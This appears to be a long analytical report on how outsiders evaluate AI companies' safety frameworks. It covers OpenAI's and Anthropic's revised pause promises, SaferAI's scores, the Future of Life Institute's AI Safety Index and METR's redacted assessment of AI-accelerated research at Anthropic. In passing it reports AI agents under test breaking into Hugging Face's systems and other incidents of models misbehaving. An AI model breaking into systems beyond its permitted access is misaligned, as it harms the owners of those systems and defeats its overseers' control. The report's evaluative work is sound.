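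The critics' reading fits the text better, because the requirement has no such condition and that row of the table mentions autonomy only where it describes the risk. OpenAI may still have meant what it now claims, since a safeguard exists to deal with a risk. But no outsider had the authority to settle the argument. Experts raised the same doubt in July, according to another Fortune (2026) report.

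Anthropic provides a small, well-documented example of a company changing its own criteria. Its first policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 the company reviewed its record and found that it had finished the latest round three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, according to a public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company explained that the deadline had made its staff rush and that the extra days had produced better tests. This may well be true, but a one-week grace period would have solved the same problem.

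### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria that the companies had not written. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the largest risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths.

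Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% meant the company did not mention the subject and 100% meant its text was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The four subject areas counted equally. Two researchers did the first scoring, one of them for three of the four areas, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

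Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from whichever competitor had written it. Suppose one company scored 75% and 10% on two criteria, and another scored 25% and 50%. Their averages would be 42.5% and 37.5%, but a company that copied the better passage on each criterion would average 62.5%.

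| Area | Median | Copying the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54% is three times the median. It is good evidence against any company's claim that firmer promises are impractical, because a competitor has already published each of them. It is weaker evidence of what companies could achieve, because it shows only that they can write such promises, and one company might struggle to keep all of them at once. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also favors any scores that the researchers set too generously.

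Campos helped write both the study and the proposal it uses as a benchmark. The researchers were independent of most of the companies, but SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and includes the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 got favorable treatment.

The researchers graded only documents, so a company can score high without being careful. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A company could also earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous.

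### Promises that no evidence could show to be broken

Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Even with every internal email, an evaluator would struggle to prove a breach, because someone at the company probably did consider a pause. Undefined terms also make breaches hard to prove. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and many relied on terms such as "severe" and "acceptable".

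OpenAI's instruction to halt development is about as firm as these documents get, but compliance with it was still hard to check. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and continued some of the rest. OpenAI arguably broke its promise if the duty to halt began that day, but if the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, the company had described its safeguards by then and had nothing left to halt. The Preparedness Framework does not settle which date counts. OpenAI mentions in its legal framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which favors the earlier date.

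OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had called the update an expectation.

### What four companies changed

The clearest changes are at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both have published their old and new texts.

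| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause scaling or delay release whenever it cannot follow its own safety procedures | 2026: delay highly capable models as needed if no competitor is close behind, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower; develop it further only if that risk is "high" or lower | 2025: release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; halt work on a Critical one until OpenAI has specified its safeguards |

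Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, instead separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends much stricter measures for the industry but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

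The two conditions for a delay do not cover what is probably the most dangerous situation. If Anthropic and two competitors were all about to build highly capable models, and one competitor was careless, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The new policy also added duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, a review by outside experts.

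OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied its release limit to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the company could already have released a very capable hacking model if safeguards brought its score down to medium. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models, but this change is smaller than it first looks because of how the 2023 limit worked.

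OpenAI's safety framework no longer sets a fixed standard for safeguards. In 2023, the company planned to rerun its tests on a model with safeguards in place and compare the result with a written definition of "medium" risk. Since 2025, the safeguards have had to reduce the risk "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what that means. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new version clearer overall but not much of a commitment, because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

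The 2025 text also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

One of OpenAI's revisions went in the other direction. In 2023, the first test for rating a model Critical in hacking was whether it could find and exploit flaws across all software projects. In 2025, the company changed the test to whether a model could do this across many well-defended critical systems, a threshold that models will reach sooner. Astra might not have met the 2023 test.

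The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers list both among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause, but the key findings do not quote the changed wording. The index recommends that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding" on pauses but does not recommend the same for Meta. It also credits both companies with improvements. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and misaligned models, and Meta's has more detail on how a disaster might happen.

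### Moving the goalposts, or admitting what one company can do?

The index's reviewers accused the four companies of loosening their own criteria and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The argument for this charge is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The companies made their promises while their models were far from the thresholds and weakened those promises as the models got closer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained that companies had once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures and now planned to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

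In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic has replaced hard limits with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Some evidence supports this. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to stop, the same month it first put safeguards at that level into effect.

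Stelling and colleagues also worry about promises that depend on what competitors do, because these could weaken standards everywhere. If each company only has to match the others, the rest can lower their standards whenever one company lowers its own slightly, and the next reduction starts from a lower level.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. This is a reason to check the reviewers' reading of the documents, but the documents support what they say about Anthropic.

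Anthropic's main defense is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. OpenAI defends its clause on competitors with a related argument, that its own restrictions do less to reduce the total risk once someone else has released a dangerous model without safeguards.

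In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

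Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but governments moved slowly. It also came to doubt that it could meet the highest security levels alone. It cites the research organization RAND, which says protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose, so it changed the promise openly.

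The argument about pausing alone is strong when careless competitors are close behind. It explains less well why Anthropic gave up the general promise in February 2026, when by its own account that situation had not yet arisen. Changing a rule early is more honest than changing it in the week of a breach, but it also means nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it. The critics are right that Anthropic changed its own criteria. Whether people are less safe as a result depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old text and how its competitors would have responded, and neither side has evidence on that.

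### How a weaker promise earns a better score

A company can improve its record of keeping promises by weakening them. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months. Over two years it runs eight rounds of tests and finishes one three days late. Another company promises to test every six months and runs four rounds in the same period, all on time. A goal-based evaluator who counts kept deadlines gives the first company 88% and the second 100%, although the first tested twice as often.

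This is close to what happened at Anthropic. A round of tests that was three days late under the old rule would have been almost three months early under the new one. In the same review, Anthropic found three other shortfalls, including tests that left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. A company that never looked for its own mistakes would have had fewer on record. Companies that signed no commitments in Seoul, such as DeepSeek, have no framework to violate.

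SaferAI's method penalizes a company for weakening its written promises, but it would give full marks for a strict promise that the company ignored. An evaluator should therefore report separately how demanding the promise is and how well the company kept it. Multiplying the two results into a single score would hide whether a company promised little or broke its promises.

Neither result shows how safe the models are. A goal-free evaluator would ignore the promises and look at what the companies did as their models became more dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures that took time and money: a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

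The framework did not necessarily cause the two-week pause. OpenAI's September post describes the pause as a response to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company with no framework might also have paused. Other measures are easier to trace to the Critical threshold. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It had previously required such monitoring only in training and tests.

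Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It also claims to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The timing is consistent with that claim, but public alarm about AI and the companies' promises to the White House in 2023 were also pushing all three toward such frameworks.

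### Fixing the text, and what the law requires

An evaluator can deal with part of the problem by saving the version of the framework in force when a company starts training a model and judging the release by that version, even if the company changes the framework in the meantime. This would be easy to do for Anthropic, which keeps its old versions online. A company then couldn't pass by rewriting a rule it was about to break, though it could still weaken the rule before training starts.

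Judging a company by the strictest earlier version of its framework would prevent it from meeting its criteria by weakening them. xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking thresholds. xAI removed them from the final version in August. Under the strictest-version rule, xAI would still be judged against them, although it could fairly reply that a draft is not a promise.

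Stricter rules are not always better. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company later concluded that this ability did not call for those safeguards at the level it had first set. A rule that never lets companies correct such mistakes would also encourage them to start with vague promises. It would be fairer to require a company to explain each retreat from its strictest text, and to have an outsider judge the explanation.

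Requiring outside approval would go further, because a company could not weaken a rule until someone with no stake in the company agreed. No company in this section requires this. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to approve the outside experts who review risk reports, but the February policy gives it no veto over changes to the company's promises. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check will not cover results.

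Current laws supply only a little of this. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. According to an early analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the attorney general enforces the law. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also adds a penalty to the paradox, since a company that misses a strict promise risks a fine it could have avoided by weakening the promise beforehand.

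Companies have begun to keep their legal promises in separate documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one that applies under SB 53. That document's top tier for hacking is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's voluntary framework, but it has no instruction to halt development. OpenAI could therefore break its voluntary promise to halt without clearly breaking the law, although SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI promises to publish important changes to the legal document, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so outsiders can check the changes only afterward.

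The European Union places more limits on companies' control over the criteria. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and it must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. Signers still have a lot of freedom in how they meet those requirements. For example, OpenAI's legal framework covers four kinds of risk. It sets out three tiers of danger for each of three risks but none for the fourth, harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory".

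## The AI Safety Index, where outsiders choose the criteria

The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on criteria they have no say over, unlike their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns for tighter control of AI. In early December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the fourth edition, published in July.

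The index falls between goal-based and goal-free evaluation. Like a goal-free evaluator, the institute mostly sets the companies' goals aside. But it fixes its criteria in advance, and most of them concern policies and disclosures rather than effects, where a goal-free evaluator would start. The index is therefore a good test of the oldest objection to goal-free evaluation, that the evaluator's goals simply replace the program's.

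### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute's staff choose the indicators and sort them into six domains. The latest edition keeps all 35 indicators from the previous one and adds two, on serious incidents and military use. Staff choose the companies mainly by how well their models rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Staff then collect company documents, news reports and the results of standard safety tests, known as benchmarks. In April 2026 they also sent each company 35 questions about things it might not have disclosed, such as how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read this evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with pluses and minuses in between.

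No formula combines the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which ones matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
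| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

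Existential safety means being prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company did better than a D+ in it.

Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after the Winter 2025 edition, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary at 2.3. The institute still calls 2.28 a C+ in one place in its text.

The last two editions are similar enough for a rough comparison, since six of the seven reviewers also served on the previous panel of eight. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 are probably too big to be noise, although the two new indicators may have contributed. The first edition, in 2024, is too different to compare because it had six companies, a partly different panel and, according to *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* in Tom's Guide, 42 indicators.

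### The institute's own goals among the criteria

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 open letter. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in the index's Winter 2025 edition that it had issued the letter itself, so companies get credit for agreeing with their evaluator's policy. Another indicator is whether they answered the evaluator's survey.

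These two indicators have little effect on a company's overall score, but the margins are also small. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, getting full marks instead of none on one of them would add 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so signing the letter could have raised its grade from an F. Z.ai's chief executive signed the letter and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba did neither. Either indicator could account for Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba.

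The existential safety domain affects the grades much more. The institute added it even though, by its own account, the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject. Without this domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-, though the top four companies would stay in the same order. The headline finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on a domain that reflects the institute's main concern.

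The objection is partly right, since an evaluator with other concerns would have published different grades. But the institute publishes its indicators, so readers can remove the ones they reject and roughly recalculate the grades. They can also ask whether each criterion is defensible, which is the test Jane Davidson sets in her reply to the objection. Existential safety is fairly easy to defend, because people need AI companies not to lose control of their systems, and executives at several of the graded companies have themselves warned of that danger. The open letter is much harder to defend, because a company could be very careful and still think a ban is bad policy.

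The institute also has an interest in the results. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million to rally Americans behind regulating AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that when the institute released the previous edition of the index, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". Low grades help the campaign, but none of this shows that anyone lowered a grade.

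### What a separate panel can fix

With outside reviewers, the institute's staff can't simply mark down a company they dislike. The reviewers are named volunteers, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The reviewers don't seem to favor the institute's supporters either. Elon Musk supported the institute early on, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), yet his company xAI got an F.

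But the institute still chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence the reviewers read. Several reviewers share its views. David Krueger has called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Their concern may come from knowing the subject well, so it doesn't prove bias, but it probably affects how strictly they grade. Stuart Russell, another reviewer, told Cumming that he wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. A reviewer who accepted his criterion but allowed a higher risk could give the same company a much better grade.

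The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that half the panel gave an A and half an F. One reviewer can also noticeably change a company's score. The Winter 2025 edition required at least three reviewers per domain. With three, a reviewer who changes their grade for a company by one full letter in one domain changes its overall score by 1/18, or about 0.06, which is twice OpenAI's drop between editions.

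Some grades are hard to explain without the reviewers' individual reasons. Alibaba got a D- in governance and Z.ai got an F, although reviewers cited retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba and no such case at Z.ai. Neither company had a public whistleblower policy. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as how the companies are run. Publishing anonymous grades with the reasons for each would let readers check, as they can with the scores for the White House promises.

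### How weights can change the winner

Suppose an index has only three domains, and two companies get these grades (all numbers are invented):

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Written policies | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Record of harm | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Average with equal weights | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Average with half the weight on harm | 2.25 | 2.50 |

Company A ranks first if the three domains have equal weight, but company B does if harm counts for half and the other two domains for a quarter each, although neither company has changed what it does.

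The real index gives its six domains equal weight, so some indicators count more than others. If reviewers treat the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in existential safety is worth 4.2% of the final score, and each of the ten in information sharing is worth 1.7%.

Anthropic's first place doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted. It leads five of the six domains and trails OpenAI slightly in the other, risk assessment. OpenAI scored 2.54 there, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and Anthropic's C+ means it scored at least 2.3. OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment made up almost all of the overall score. The lower rankings depend more on the weights. Without the current harms domain, for example, xAI would be about level with Alibaba.

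### More about documents than about harm

The domains for safety frameworks, governance and information sharing make up half of the final score and mostly concern what companies have written, signed or disclosed. The current harms domain is the only one devoted to outcomes. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and one reviewer said passing these shows only "basic functionality". The institute concedes that the domain probably understates real harm.

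The new indicator on serious incidents improves this. Reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children, and noted a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Both companies did badly in the domain. Anthropic ranked first with a B-, even though reviewers also criticized its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used its model. A goal-free evaluator would prioritize finding out, but the index's reviewers had only public reports and the companies' own answers.

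The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a careless company from a secretive one, a weakness the index shares with the White House scores. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

Relying on documents can also favor companies from countries where publishing safety policies is normal. One indicator is whether a company reported to a voluntary scheme run by the G7, which China is not part of. To correct for this, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and warns that a lack of voluntary promises may partly reflect a different legal system. But reviewers still have to decide how to weigh a Chinese company's legal duty against an American company's promise.

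Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which a reviewer said the company's weakened promise to pause had undermined frameworks across the industry. Reviewers also praised the new framework's detail and its plans for outside checks, which may have outweighed the weaker promise. SaferAI's earlier ranking also put Anthropic first, but the grade does not independently support that ranking because SaferAI supplied this domain's indicators and much of its evidence.

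Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own, because the businesses that download them can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for the indicator on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, since anyone can modify an open model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or why the institute found no risk assessment for its main model. EleutherAI made a similar complaint about another scorecard, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, and added that it gave too much weight to problems that companies could fix on paper "without making real change".

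### Has the index changed anything?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The index can be judged by that goal, and the easiest evidence to find is whether companies answer its survey. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that three of seven did in July 2025. Five of eight did that winter, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering, and five of nine did in 2026, when Meta began and xAI stopped. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he has a stake in the index's success, and minutes of those discussions would be better evidence.

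The clearest case of a company doing what the index recommended is Meta, which completed the survey after the Winter 2025 edition advised it to. But completing the survey affected the evaluation rather than safety. The same edition recommended signing the European Union's code of practice, and Meta still has not signed. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take advanced AI risks more seriously, but this followed a change in its leadership, which could explain the shift without the index.

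The index is more likely to have affected Anthropic's whistleblower policy. In late 2025, the company promised to publish the policy, and the institute listed the promise as progress. By June 2026, Anthropic had published its rules for employees who report breaches of its safety framework, though its broader whistleblower policy remains internal. Anthropic told the institute that it had updated the published version to fit the framework's new edition. Some revision would therefore have happened without the index, but the index may have encouraged Anthropic to publish them.

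The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which the Future of Life Institute considers most important, despite the bad publicity. In each of the last two editions, reviewers told Anthropic to replace its vague danger thresholds with numbers. Its overall score has hardly changed, going from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.67 and then 2.66 in the next two editions. Anthropic could still have made some improvement if reviewers expect more as models become more dangerous, and the companies might have done worse without the index.

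The index may have side effects too. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". This advice is useful if the easy steps make people safer, but it could also lead companies to publish a policy and ignore it. The institute partly guards against this by grading companies' treatment of whistleblowers separately from their written rules. Meta lost credit there for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticizing it.

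The index may also lead customers to take first place as proof of a safe product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The low grades probably limit this risk, since few companies would advertise a C+.

The institute uses a leaderboard to choose companies, so researchers could estimate the index's effect by comparing companies whose models barely made the list with similar companies that barely missed it. They would record which companies later published whistleblower policies or began testing for dangerous abilities. But each group would have only a few companies, and the ones left out might copy the ones on the list. Interviewing the staff who made each decision would help, particularly if the researchers asked what prompted it before mentioning the index.

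## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the independence of evaluators

The people who scored companies on the White House promises and for the AI Safety Index worked mostly from what the companies had published. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, study its internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its answer, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

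If AI helps build the next AI, new models may arrive faster than anyone can check them. A company that produces a new generation every six months instead of every twelve gives outside reviewers half as long to study each one. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic decides when it has reached this threshold, as it does with the others.

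### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and how much the company used AI.

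Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released and could ask the company's researchers what they meant. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. It could look for inconsistencies in Anthropic's scores but could not rerun the tests.

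### What "twice as fast" means

No single test can track several years of AI progress, because models eventually get almost everything on it right. The research group Epoch AI designed an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points the next year, the new rate would be 1.9 times the old one.

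METR's main estimate was in fact 1.9, but other ways of doing the calculation gave quite different results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

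The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on a test has improved a little if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the rest, and a lot if they are much harder. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

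METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. The scores of the newest unreleased models, however, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

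METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that the public can't see, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can say exactly what is wanted and grade the result. Much research isn't well specified, and an AI model that is very good at running experiments may still be poor at choosing which ones to run.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

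To work out how much AI had helped, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR acknowledges that the 80% is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

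One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for a training run to finish, and the experiment may not produce anything useful. The evaluators of Canada's AI strategy relied much more on self-reports, asking professors what the funding had made possible.

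### The version of the August report that the public read

Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration three months earlier, in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version and found it less definite. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

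METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public statement, "not yet twice as fast", was true at least by that indicator, but it understated the acceleration because readers could easily imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for accelerated research. Finding the difference between the two versions required reading both, which is good evidence that inside access is worth having.

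METR had already criticized the same part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

### A threshold met on expectations

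Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold as it stood in the July 2026 edition of the policy. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

1. it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
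2. the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR used the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and Anthropic chooses which period that is. Suppose scores rose by an average of 10 points a year in METR's period and now rise by 20. By METR's measure, the rate of progress has doubled. If the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 13 points a year, the policy's ratio is only about 1.5. If AI was already helping in 2025 and the best earlier rate was 8 points a year, the ratio is 2.5.

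Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Cotra reports that in the week METR published, the company stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

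Either an observation or an expectation is enough under the policy, but the distinction matters for judging the company's earlier statements. If Anthropic had said that it observed the doubling, people would have asked when the doubling began and whether the August report should have mentioned it. An expectation doesn't settle whether the report should have mentioned the doubling, and outsiders can't check the forecast until the future models exist. But a company that acts on a forecast gives more warning than one that waits for proof, which is presumably why the policy includes expectations.

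METR's report may have prompted the decision, which came five days later, but Anthropic had already said it was close. Companies are also liable for misleading investors in these filings, so Anthropic's lawyers had their own reasons to be careful. Early drafts of the amended filing would show whether the wording changed after Anthropic's staff read METR's conclusions.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, because in February 2026 the company gave up its general promise to pause. It still has to publish risk reports and to delay highly capable models in the two competitive situations its policy describes. Anthropic reported slowing some of its training in September, but Cotra links this to a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, not to the threshold.

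### Evidence that only METR could read

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

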